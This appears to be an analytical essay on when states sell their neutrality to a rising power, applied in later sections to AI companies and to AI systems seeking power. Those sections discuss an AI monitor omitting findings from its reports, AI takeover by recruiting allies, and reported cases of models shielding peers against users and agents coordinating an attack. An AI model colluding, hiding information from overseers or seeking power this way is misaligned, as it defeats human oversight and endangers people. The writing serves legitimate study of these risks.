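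Crawford distinguishes states that buy neutrality to defend themselves from states that buy it to expand. A defender buys off lesser threats so that it can concentrate on the main one, while an expanding state does it to isolate its next victim. The offers can look identical, and either kind of buyer will claim to be defending itself. A defender's offer can also fail. Britain tried to win over Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy joined Germany in June 1940.

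### What a payment is made of

A target's safety after the sale also depends on what the buyer hands over. Treasure gives little protection because the buyer can take it back, as Jin did.

Land is a better payment for neutrality if it is easier to defend than the target's existing land and if the target can hold it against the buyer. Phraates lost hilly Gordyene at once, but Parthia kept northern Mesopotamia, where the open country suited its mounted archers and where it later beat Crassus. Stalin's buffer in eastern Europe helped him much less because the army had not fortified it in time.

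The earlier calculation for payments in land and fleets also applies to weapons, but a target may depend on the buyer for ammunition and spare parts. In 1940 Germany sold the Soviet Union an unfinished heavy cruiser, the *Lützow*. German technicians worked slowly on it, and it was still incomplete when Germany invaded the next year. The Soviets used its installed guns to shell German troops outside Leningrad.

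A hostage gives the buyer's ruler a personal reason to keep his promise, but this protects the target only if he cares more about the hostage than about the conquest, and only while the target keeps the hostage. Parthia had learned this from Tigranes, whom Armenia's king gave to the Parthians as a hostage around 120 BC. About 25 years later, they let him go home to rule in return for some border valleys. He retook the valleys and then invaded Mesopotamia.

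An outside guarantee gives a third state the power to punish the buyer. The guarantor must be strong enough to matter, and it must not be the rival the buyer is about to defeat. Russia's release from the Black Sea clauses had such backing, because all the powers at London agreed to it and Germany could not have cancelled it alone. The great powers had guaranteed Belgium since 1839. Their guarantee failed to deter Germany in 1914, but it helped bring Britain into the war, and Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation.

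Supplies delivered in instalments mainly protect the buyer. Britain and the United States could cut off Spain's oil if Franco broke the bargain, but nothing Spain had received would have stopped an Allied invasion. This mattered little to Spain, which did not expect one. A target that does expect an attack should ask for something it can use without the buyer's cooperation, and do so before the buyer's rival has fallen.

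### How often great powers combine against the strongest

A target deciding whether to refuse also needs to know whether other states are likely to resist. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarise their earlier finding that European great powers between 1495 and 1999 systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. According to Fiammenghi's *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, this balancing began when the strongest land power held about a third of the system's military resources.

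The pattern was different at sea. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that a more dominant leading sea power faced fewer and smaller opposing coalitions. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups. Their explanation, in a passage reproduced in American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), is that large armies can cross borders, seize land and depose governments, while sea powers have small armies and mostly want markets. Other states may resent bad terms of trade without fearing for their existence. This would help explain why Spain could take British help so easily.

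Fiammenghi doubts the result for sea powers. Portugal and the Netherlands count as leading powers in the data, and he is not surprised that no one combined against states that never came close to dominating anyone. His objection weakens the evidence from the early centuries but does not apply to Britain in the nineteenth century or the United States after 1991.

Fiammenghi offers another explanation for the United States, arguing that a state becomes safer as it grows, then less safe as others combine against it, and safer again when it is too strong for any coalition to stop. He puts the first turning point at a third of all military power, following Levy and Thompson, and the second at about 45%. The second would in principle be 50%, but he lowers it to account for the difficulty of holding an alliance together.

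Between those two points, the number of states a buyer must neutralize depends on its share of total power. Suppose it faces four equal powers. If the buyer holds 35% of the total, each of the others has a little over 16%. With one of them neutral, the remaining three still have about 49%, so the buyer needs a second sale to gain the advantage. If the buyer holds 45%, each of the others has just under 14%, and one sale is enough because it leaves the other three with 41%. Each target is therefore more likely to be pivotal when the buyer is close to the upper limit. A target should ask the most for its neutrality then, but it also has the most reason to fear that another state will sell first.

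The European record may not be typical. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues examined eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years, including Assyria, Rome and ancient China, and found no general tendency towards balance. One state often came to dominate the rest, and its success depended heavily on whether it could administer conquered territory and so add the defeated states' strength to its own. Hui, whose work on Qin reached a similar conclusion, was one of the nine, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Nexon (2009), reviewing four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, also concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics.

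None of these studies isolates the effect of fearing to be next. An alliance may form because of an old quarrel, and a coalition may fail to form because its potential members are poor, divided or far apart, even if none of them took a payment. Counting the states that resist can also mislead, because a buyer can fail after buying neutrality from nearly every state if the few that refuse are strong enough. Fiammenghi points out that Austria fought Napoleon almost alone in 1809 and many smaller states sided with France, but what Denmark or Saxony did made little difference to French security.

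CNA's study of nine attempts to divide an opponent's alliances offers some evidence on whether payment works better than pressure. Six of the nine were recent efforts by Russia or China.

| Methods the divider used | Cases | Success | Mixed result | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Included rewards | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Only threats or subversion | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Three of the four failures in the second row brought the allies closer together. Nine selected cases cannot establish a rate, and most of the targets were not deciding whether to let one neighbour conquer another. But the difference fits Crawford's view that accommodation divides opponents better than threats do.

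### Whether states keep their pacts

Other studies examine whether states keep their promises. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds that, from 1816 to 1944, states honoured their alliance commitments about three quarters of the time when a war made those commitments apply. Violations were more likely among major powers, non-democracies, and states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed.

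A rising power is usually a major power, and its strength has by definition changed, so a target should expect it to keep its promises less often than the average. The figure also covers several kinds of promise, including promises to fight alongside an ally. For neutrality, it measures whether the state that promised to stand aside did so, but a target wants to know whether the rising power will leave it alone afterwards.

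*Contracting for Peace* (2010), by Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme, compares pairs of states with and without non-aggression pacts and finds that those with pacts were less likely to fight each other. This is a reason not to treat the German-Soviet pact of 1939 as proof that all such promises are worthless. But governments that already expect peace may be more likely to sign, and most of the pacts had nothing to do with a war against a third state. Pacts between satisfied neighbours in peacetime are a poor guide to those a conqueror offers just before an invasion.

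### The offers that left no record

No dataset measures how often a buyer later attacks the state it paid. To build one, researchers would need a list of offers, including refused ones, that records the payment, what happened to the rival and what the buyer did over the following decades. Treaty collections contain only the bargains that both sides accepted and wrote down.

The missing offers could distort the record a great deal. Suppose that of 100 possible targets, 40 would sell their neutrality and 60 would refuse because they fear being attacked next. The buyer correctly expects 30 of the 60 to refuse and never approaches them. The other 30 refuse, but 20 do so in private, leaving no record. Historians then find 40 sales and 10 refusals, and conclude that four targets in five will sell, when the true figure is two in five.

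Betrayals are hard to count for a similar reason. Targets with good reason to trust a buyer are more likely to sell to it, so the share of sellers it later attacks would understate the danger to those that refused. Famous cases overstate the danger, since stories like Yu's are retold because they ended badly.

Even deciding what counts as a betrayal is difficult, as the best-documented sales show:

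| Target | Buyer and date of sale | Years until they fought | Who started that war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu | Jin, 658 BC | 3 | Jin |
| Parthia | Rome, 66 BC | 12 | Rome |
| Prussia | France, 1795 | 11 | Prussia |
| France | Prussia, 1866 | 4 | France |
| Russia | Prussia, 1870 | 44 | Germany |
| Soviet Union | Germany, 1939 | 2 | Germany |
| Spain | Britain, 1940 | Never | |

Six of the seven targets later fought the buyer. Prussia and France declared war themselves, though both had come to see the buyer as a danger. By the time Russia fought Germany, the German emperor and chancellor who had made the bargain had been replaced. Counting only attacks that the buyer began within 20 years gives three betrayals in seven cases, and in one of those three the buyer, Rome, was defeated at Carrhae.

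## Whether a leading AI state or company could buy off its rivals

A government or company that leads in AI could offer its rivals money, a promise of protection or access to its models in return for not combining against it. It would have reason to do this only while its rivals could still stop it together. Once it had more than half of all the power, as in the junta model, it would no longer need their neutrality.

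### How far ahead the leaders are

No company appears to be near that point. On 17 November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its Intelligence Index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with about 62 points (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, it ranked Google's new model third, with 61 (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google's best model had scored 50 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version of the index on 27 October, so Google gained 11 points in about three weeks.

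The gap between countries is longer but still short. For models that anyone can download, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best downloadable Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from its own index that downloadable models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026.

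These figures depend on which tests are used. The lead over downloadable models grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its index to rely more on private questions. *How far behind are open models?* likewise found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Raschka points out that developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

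These scores do not sum the way power does in the junta model, since three AI models with 60 points each do not make a coalition of 180. A better measure would count each side's chips, money, factories and armed forces. A three-month lead matters only if the leader can use it to do something its rivals cannot later undo.

A leading American company would also have many rivals to pay. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Paying one would leave the others competing, and people could keep using any model they had already downloaded, whatever its developer later agreed to.

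The United States needs more than neutrality from its partners. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A supplier that stayed neutral but stopped selling would seriously harm the United States.

### A race between growth and combination

The 2026 essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* examines whether a leader could grow faster than its rivals can respond. It compares the size and growth rate of the leader's power with how readily the others combine and how strong they would be together. The leader reaches "escape velocity" if it gains enough power to keep growing unchecked before the others can recognise the threat, coordinate and act.

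The essay lists three beliefs that would lead Anthropic to expect one company to do this. AI could replace so much human labour that a small competitor could no longer win by being cleverer or quicker. AI could speed up its own improvement. And some time between 2027 and 2029, it could do all the work of the best AI researchers. According to the essay, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months.

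The value of a side deal depends on how fast the leader is growing, as an invented example shows. Suppose the leader has half as much power as all the others combined, and this ratio doubles every year. The leader matches them in 12 months. If a target with a quarter of the others' power agrees to stay neutral, the leader has to match only the remaining three quarters, which takes 7 months. If the others need 9 months to form a coalition, the deal determines whether they form it in time. If the ratio doubles only every three years, the leader needs 36 months without the deal and 21 with it, so the coalition forms in time either way.

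The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. According to the essay, Napoleon, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan succeeded while they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once they slowed down. Its best example of rivals combining is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. But Stalin had sold Hitler his neutrality and changed sides only because Germany attacked him. An AI leader that kept growing without attacking anyone would not give its opponents this reason to combine. Qin's conquest of China also counts against the argument. Qin fought its neighbours for more than a century and still won, which suggests that rivals with time to combine may fight each other instead.

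The essay cites a price war that Meta started, cooperation among large AI companies on downloadable models, and Anthropic's disputes with the American government as early signs of resistance to Anthropic. The first two are weak evidence, because companies also cut prices and form industry groups against ordinary competitors. The disputes with the government matter more, because a company with $47 billion in revenue still operates under a state that can regulate it or buy from someone else. In reply to a comment, the author said that if OpenAI and Anthropic stay evenly matched, the most likely hegemon is a group within the American government together with a few developers at those companies.

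While a company remains weaker than its government, its offers are safer to accept than a conqueror's. Courts can enforce its contracts, unless competition law forbids them. Its rivals would lose customers but keep their independence, so it may be able to compensate them, as the seller could in the exclusive-contract experiments. If the company became stronger than the government, courts could no longer hold it to its contracts, and its rivals' independence would no longer be protected.

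### Backing one superpower

Most states cannot hope to lead in AI. A middle power, such as Britain or Japan, could instead support one superpower and hope that it wins and then leaves its supporters alone. The researchers who named this strategy the "Vassal's Wager" think it is a bad bet. For it to succeed, the patron must be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It must also keep control of that AI, avoid a devastating war with the other superpower, and respect its supporter's sovereignty when nobody can make it do so. If each of these has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the wager has a 24% chance of succeeding.

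But a middle power that refuses to take sides would still suffer from a great war or from AI that escaped human control. If the middle power cannot stop either superpower by itself, its refusal changes little, and the fifth premise of the case for refusing is false. The wager may then be its least bad choice, even at 24%.

The same researchers therefore propose a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. Anyone who developed dangerous AI outside an agreed verification system would face rising penalties, ending in complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat such development as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's population and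 20% of its economic output. Members would impose penalties together so that no single member bore all the retaliation.

Under the 20% rule, nobody has to resist alone, but the rule does less to prevent side deals. Members would give up the leader's AI services at once, and the leader could offer those services to any member willing to leave. A coalition with a fifth of world output would also have a smaller economy than the United States at market exchange rates.

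The treaty's designers expect membership to become more attractive as more states join, until each superpower might join to weaken the other. They concede that trade penalties may fail once a superpower believes it can achieve total victory. So the treaty would have to come early, when fewer governments take the danger seriously.

### Trading support for access

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that middle powers should bargain with the United States instead of joining against it. He expects American companies to build superintelligence, but thinks China might build it first or win the industrial race that follows. He therefore thinks the United States needs its allies' chips, diplomacy and armed forces. In return, he says, the allies should insist on continued access to the best American AI and to new military technology.

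They will get good terms only if they have an alternative, and Davidson thinks China is the only one. If the United States refused access and China offered it, he thinks they should be willing to sell China their chips and chipmaking equipment. He admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable.

Davidson also suggests ways an ally could make it damaging for the United States to cut off its access to AI. The ally could host data centres for American companies, use their AI widely and buy shares in them. Later, it could demand kill switches that would let it destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. He hopes that access alone might keep these countries prosperous. For that to happen, most of the gains from AI would have to go to the owners of factories, skills and brands rather than to AI companies, and most of those owners would have to be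 outside the United States.

The allies in this plan are pivotal because China is still competing, so the fifth premise holds and their refusal would matter. But the chips they sell might help remove China as a competitor. If the United States won that way, it would lose its main reason to keep supplying the allies, just as Jin had no more use for Yu after Guo fell. A kill switch might still protect them, since they could use it without American cooperation, but a country with much better AI might be able to disable it first.

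Buying shares weakens the fourth premise, that the people who decide are the ones who would lose. A government with a large stake in a leading AI company has some influence over it, but its finances and its citizens' pensions then depend on the company's success. Ministers would find it harder to resist the company if its growth paid for their budget.

One of Davidson's readers asked whether the middle powers would remain a bloc or make separate arrangements with the United States, and the plan depends heavily on the answer. A country whose firms make a machine that nobody else can make is pivotal by itself, so it can bargain alone. Once these suppliers have signed, a country that isn't pivotal and has only diplomatic support to offer can expect poor terms, like the last targets in Genicot and Ray's model.

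Davidson proposes a second stage in case access is not enough. The middle powers would demand that US superintelligence be built to refuse to help the United States attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else. He advises the middle powers to press for this restriction from the start, because their leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead.

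### Whether a promise to spare others can be believed

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what would make such a promise credible. They imagine that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other countries combined, and ask whether it could convince its adversaries beforehand that it would not use this lead to threaten their survival. The adversaries in the paper are deciding whether to start a preventive war, but a state deciding whether to sell its neutrality would need the same assurance.

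Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a US promise has to hold when the country is much stronger than it is now. Its behavior under today's constraints may be a poor guide to how it would behave without them, and a penalty that looks huge today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already in office.

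The second problem can undo a sincere promise. Suppose a target thinks there is an 80% chance that the present government would spare it, and a 10% chance each year that such a government turns aggressive. After five years the target's confidence has fallen to 47%, below the 50% that a target needed before it would sell in the earlier example about hope.

Governments usually try to make promises believable by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the leader pays.

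| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Makes an attack less attractive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Research on making AI respect sovereignty | No |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes |

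Their model shows why the last column matters. The leader is either aggressive or restrained, meaning it gains nothing from dominating others. The leader sends a signal, and the adversary then decides whether to attack before the leader becomes too strong. If the adversary waits, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and an early war would cost it 30. If the penalty for breaking its promise is 60, the aggressive leader makes the same promise as a restrained one, waits until it is strong, breaks its word and comes out 40 ahead. The adversary therefore learns nothing from the promise. Once the penalty reaches 100, even an aggressive leader has no reason to attack. The penalty then makes the promise credible, though the adversary still can't tell which kind of leader made it.

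A sunk cost does not have this effect. If the leader has spent 60 to show its good intentions, that money is gone whether or not it attacks, so domination is still worth 100 to it. An aggressive leader may even be more willing to pay than a restrained one, because it has more to gain from avoiding an early war.

The model allows one exception, in which only a restrained leader makes the promise. This requires an aggressive leader to be so afraid of its rivals catching up that it would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. The penalty must also be even larger, at least 130 in this example.

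Public pledges are unlikely to carry penalties of that size. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Other states normally punish bad faith in later dealings, but a country that dominates them all may not care. It would still have some reason to protect its reputation, since ruling the world by force may be less appealing than being rich and admired, but Patell and Guest think this probably isn't enough on its own.

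They also suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. This mainly addresses the type-shift problem by making the promise depend less on one person's intentions. The legislation would require careful drafting. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a first strike with AI weapons might meet neither condition.

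An escrow would impose a larger penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. This resembles Davidson's kill switch, with the advantage that the United States could leave the chips there indefinitely and keep using them. But Patell and Guest warn that the chips might become a small part of US wealth, or that the United States might seize them at the moment it attacked.

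### Binding the AI instead of the government

If no penalty is large enough, the leader could try to make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The leader might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks, or AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other states, even when its own government orders it to. The first premise requires the leader to be both willing and able to attack. Penalties are meant to reduce its willingness, while a guarantee would remove its ability.

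A modest step in this direction is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they intend their AI to behave. This would show that the United States valued sovereignty when it wrote the document, and a public process for changing the text would give others some warning. But a specification alone is more a pledge than a guarantee, because the United States could change the text and training does not always make an AI follow it.

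A real guarantee is much harder to give. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model can cheaply train the refusals away. Other states would have to verify that the AI systems they know about are safe and that there are no secret ones. Ordinary research by a harmless AI might still lead to weapons. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same limits.

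Davidson runs into much the same difficulty from the other direction. In his optimistic case, the United States gives up little by ruling out conquest of its allies, because it does not want to conquer them and gains their cooperation in return. In his pessimistic case, it must be unable to attack them even if it retrains the AI, switches it off, builds a stronger one or sends soldiers to destroy the data centres. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, which Americans might consider insane. To verify the arrangement, other countries would have to judge who would win a civil war between the American government and its AI.

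Davidson expects that in practice the United States would hand over control gradually, with no clear moment after which people could not take it back. A target would therefore have to give up its leverage during the handover without knowing whether the guarantee was binding yet.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when adversaries are uncertain. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival. It may also expect any advantage to be temporary. Several weak measures together might then reassure it enough to prevent a war. But the same doubts also make a target willing to stay neutral for less, so they would help a leader that wanted to dominate as much as a restrained one.

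### Whether AI would give anyone a decisive advantage

Many researchers doubt that AI could give one country such a lead. The leading country would have to limit the damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study by Coates which concludes that this is unlikely. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others think that spies would steal the leader's advances before it could benefit much from them. Even a brilliant design would also have to go through procurement and production before it became a weapon.

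If the sceptics are right, a nuclear-armed target, like Parthia, can sell its neutrality and still defend itself afterwards. The leader would also still need other states, so a ruined reputation would hurt it more and its promises would be easier to believe. Davidson advises middle powers with nuclear weapons to keep an arsenal that can survive a first strike, which makes sense whether or not the sceptics are right.

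Countries without nuclear weapons gain less from these doubts. They also have to consider what they could lose without being invaded. Davidson mentions the possibility of the United States producing 99% of the world's output. A country that depended on it for AI, weapons and most of its income might keep its borders but no longer set its own policy, which is what Grey feared for France in 1914.

Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. This makes a preventive war less likely, but it also weakens the second premise, that the target foresees the attack. They think states might still risk nuclear war if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

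### A short interval works both ways

Rapid AI progress would remove one reason for a government to sell its neutrality, because the loss would come soon. Under the acceptance rule, even an impatient government gives nearly full weight to a loss a year away, and the ministers who accepted the payment would probably still be in office when the loss came.

But rapid progress also leaves less time to act on the fear. In the example of the leader with half the others' combined power, suppose that the others become alarmed only when the leader reaches 80%, and that they need 9 months to form a coalition. If the ratio of the leader's power to theirs doubles every year, they have about 4 months before the leader draws level. If it doubles every three years, they have nearly 12 months. In the faster case, they see the danger and care about it, but they refuse too late to change the outcome.

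Slower AI progress gives rivals more time to respond, but it makes another year of access to the leader's AI more tempting, because the loss they risk is further away. The leader can also make a series of small demands, as in Fearon's model. Meanwhile, rivals that accept access may build their economies around the leader's AI and find it harder to give up.

Governments could prepare for the fast case by agreeing in advance on what would trigger joint action and what each would do. If that cut the time they need from 9 months to 3, they could still combine after becoming alarmed at 80%. They would need a trigger they could observe, such as a country's share of the world's AI computing power, since the strongest models may be unreleased.

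## Whether AI systems would sell each other out

An AI system could seek power for itself, against the wishes of the people who run it. It would then be the one trying to buy neutrality, and its targets would be other AI systems and human groups such as companies and governments. An AI might stand aside by staying silent. For instance, an AI that a developer uses to watch other AIs could leave what it has seen out of its reports.

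The optimistic argument is that few AIs would agree to stay neutral while another AI gained power. If many AIs with different goals coexist, each could be the next victim of one that comes to dominate, so each has reason to expose it early. People would benefit even if no AI cared about them.

### A law that AIs need among themselves

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among AIs far more capable than people to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson concludes that a shared law matters more than whether AIs have the right values. If AIs use the same law among themselves as with people, people could live comfortably on what they own.

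In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that people hold back from attacking a minority because they might be the next victims. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next. A majority could also rob a small group such as retirees, but organising one robbery would make the next one easier, so its members would have more reason to fear each other. Groups with many ties to the rest of society are especially hard to rob, because they hear of the plan early, retaliate and suggest other victims. Hanson therefore wants AIs to trade and borrow through the same institutions as people, and to become powerful gradually.

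A later essay, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Plotters have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them, which is hard whether or not the members feel compassion. According to the essay, this protection is weaker if a clear line separates people from AIs and no equally clear line divides the AIs, because the AIs may then expect that only people would be robbed.

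The chance of further attacks can decide whether an AI joins the first one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would gain 5 by joining an attack on people and lose 100 if the other AIs later turned on it. If the other AIs are certain to attack one of ten AI groups next, and each group is equally likely to be the victim, its expected loss is 10, so it refuses. If there is a 60% chance that the attacks will stop with people, its expected loss falls to 4, so it joins.

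Hanson's comparison of humans to retirees is a poor one because no AI expects to become human. Most workers expect to retire, and many have retired parents, so a law that let workers rob retirees would threaten the workers too.

AIs might still split into groups among themselves. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 AI agents vote on a leader, or on which members to remove. When the agents could see which family of models each belonged to, they split along those labels. They also split when the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, but not when there were no labels. Agents lost nothing by being removed, so the experiment cannot show whom an AI would sacrifice to save itself. It does suggest that after attacking people, AIs could easily find a new way to divide themselves.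 This supports Hanson, because an AI would then have more reason to fear being attacked next.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, argues that people and AIs are now in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other, although conflict would badly harm both. It proposes giving AIs a stake in human law through rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm, which would let the two sides make many small, mutually profitable deals instead. This seems most useful while people still have something that AIs want to buy. After that, Hanson's retirees would have to rely mostly on the AIs' fear of each other for protection.

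### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) describes conquests in which the local powers did not unite against the invaders. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor and allied with some of the Inca generals. The Spanish then ruled through Manco Inca, who eventually rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

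Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology and more experience with this kind of diplomacy. He concludes that an AI with a tiny share of the world's power might take over in mildly favourable circumstances. It might do so through people, for example by advising one human faction until the AI became the real ruler.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. When critics pointed to the effects of disease, he limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. His third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, succeeded in the Indian Ocean without the help of plague or civil war, though Afonso was seizing ports rather than empires.

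Specialists on Mexico such as Ross Hassig and Matthew Restall give the local allies a much larger part in the conquest. The most important ally, Tlaxcala, had fought the Aztecs for decades, and the Aztecs had cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. Tlaxcala also fought Cortés before joining him. Its leaders had good reason to think the Aztecs were the greater danger, since the Spanish were only a few hundred men. The leaders could not have known how many more Spaniards would cross the ocean, or that smallpox would kill so many people.

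Tlaxcala also did better than most of Cortés's allies. The Spanish crown let Tlaxcalan nobles keep running local affairs and did not hand their people over to individual conquerors for labour and tribute. Tlaxcala still lost its independence, and epidemics killed most of its people over the next century.

A large local coalition did most of the fighting, so Kokotajlo's comparison is less useful as evidence that a tiny force can defeat an empire. It is better evidence that a weak newcomer can recruit allies who fear someone else more. A company or government facing a dangerous competitor might accept an AI's help for the same reason, before it had any cause to fear the AI.

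### Whether AIs would see the danger and care about it

A very capable AI should be better than the duke of Yu at predicting what a buyer will do. In the junta model, this foresight keeps the weaker players safe, but it also lets a target see when refusing would change nothing.

Language models can already reason backwards from the end of a simple game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models, including GPT-5, play 320 games in which each player chose every round whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking an opponent that held back and worst by holding back while the opponent attacked. Both players did better under peace than when they attacked each other.

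| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
| --- | --- |
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two players, exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who could exchange public messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

In the ten-round version, the models reasoned that the opponent would attack in the last round, so they should attack in the round before, and so on back to the start. They attacked after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds. Foresight made these models more aggressive because nothing they did could make the last round safe. The game did not include payments for staying neutral, so it does not show whether the same foresight would make a target refuse such a payment.

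AIs may also have short horizons, because developers now replace their leading models within months. Suppose an AI cares only about what happens while it is running, and its developer has a 10% chance of replacing it each month. It then has a 28% chance of still running after a year. If selling its neutrality adds 50 percentage points to the chance that it will lose 100 in a year's time, it will sell for 14, instead of the 50 it would require if it were certain to still be running.

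An AI with goals that outlast it, such as making a company richer or keeping people safe, would count the whole loss even if it expected its developer to shut it down tomorrow. But it might find the buyer's offer more attractive if it expected a successor with different goals. An AI that sees a 10% chance of its successor keeping its goals could double that chance by accepting the buyer's promise to preserve them, even if it thinks the buyer is only 20% likely to keep its word. Nobody seems to have tested how models bargain when they expect a successor.

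### Copies with nothing to fear from each other

Developers can run thousands of copies of one AI, and copies that share a goal have no reason to fear each other. In the earlier example, Three would not help Four remove Five for fear of being next. But if Three and Four are copies with the same goal, Three does not care which of them is left at the end, so they can combine to remove Five.

Users may give copies of the same model different goals. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each instructed to get the most for its own group. When GPT-4.1 played all three and two votes were enough to pass an offer, they passed 15 of 24 offers, each at the expense of one group. When all three had to agree, they passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. So copies working for different users did sell each other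 out when they did not need the victim's consent, though the winners had no later round to worry about.

Telling a model that it is playing against itself has inconsistent effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models decide how many of 10 points to put into a shared pot each round. Being told that the other player was also GPT-4o led GPT-4o to give about 2.3 fewer points when both players were instructed to favour the common good, and about 3 more when both were instructed to maximise their own points. Both effects nearly disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions. These models are now old, and the opponent in this part of the study was really a different model.

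In January 2026, one developer tested AI models on So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three colleagues designed so that players need allies but have to betray them to win. Over 162 games, Gemini 3 Flash often persuaded weaker models to let it hold their chips in an "alliance bank", then kept them. It won 90% of the long games. When four copies of Gemini played each other, they didn't use the bank and agreed to take turns. This is weak evidence that copies treat each other better, because the developer ran only 16 such games. Each copy won about a quarter of them, but that proves little, since four identical players would do so on average however badly they behaved.

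AIs may also protect each other without being copies of one another or being offered anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all the models tested, from several developers, protected another model against users' wishes, and did so more for models that had cooperated with them. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI's agents spent several days coordinating an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some AIs might therefore stay neutral towards an AI seeking power even if it offered them nothing.

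### Promises that AIs could prove, and goals they could merge

Different AIs might still make promises that states cannot. If a target could inspect the buyer's code and confirm that it would never attack, the commitment problem would disappear. The two could also merge. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company works for its owners. Dai suggested that AIs might find merging much more attractive, since they could create a third AI to pursue both sets of goals. Both could watch it being built and hand over their resources gradually, so that neither gains much by cheating.

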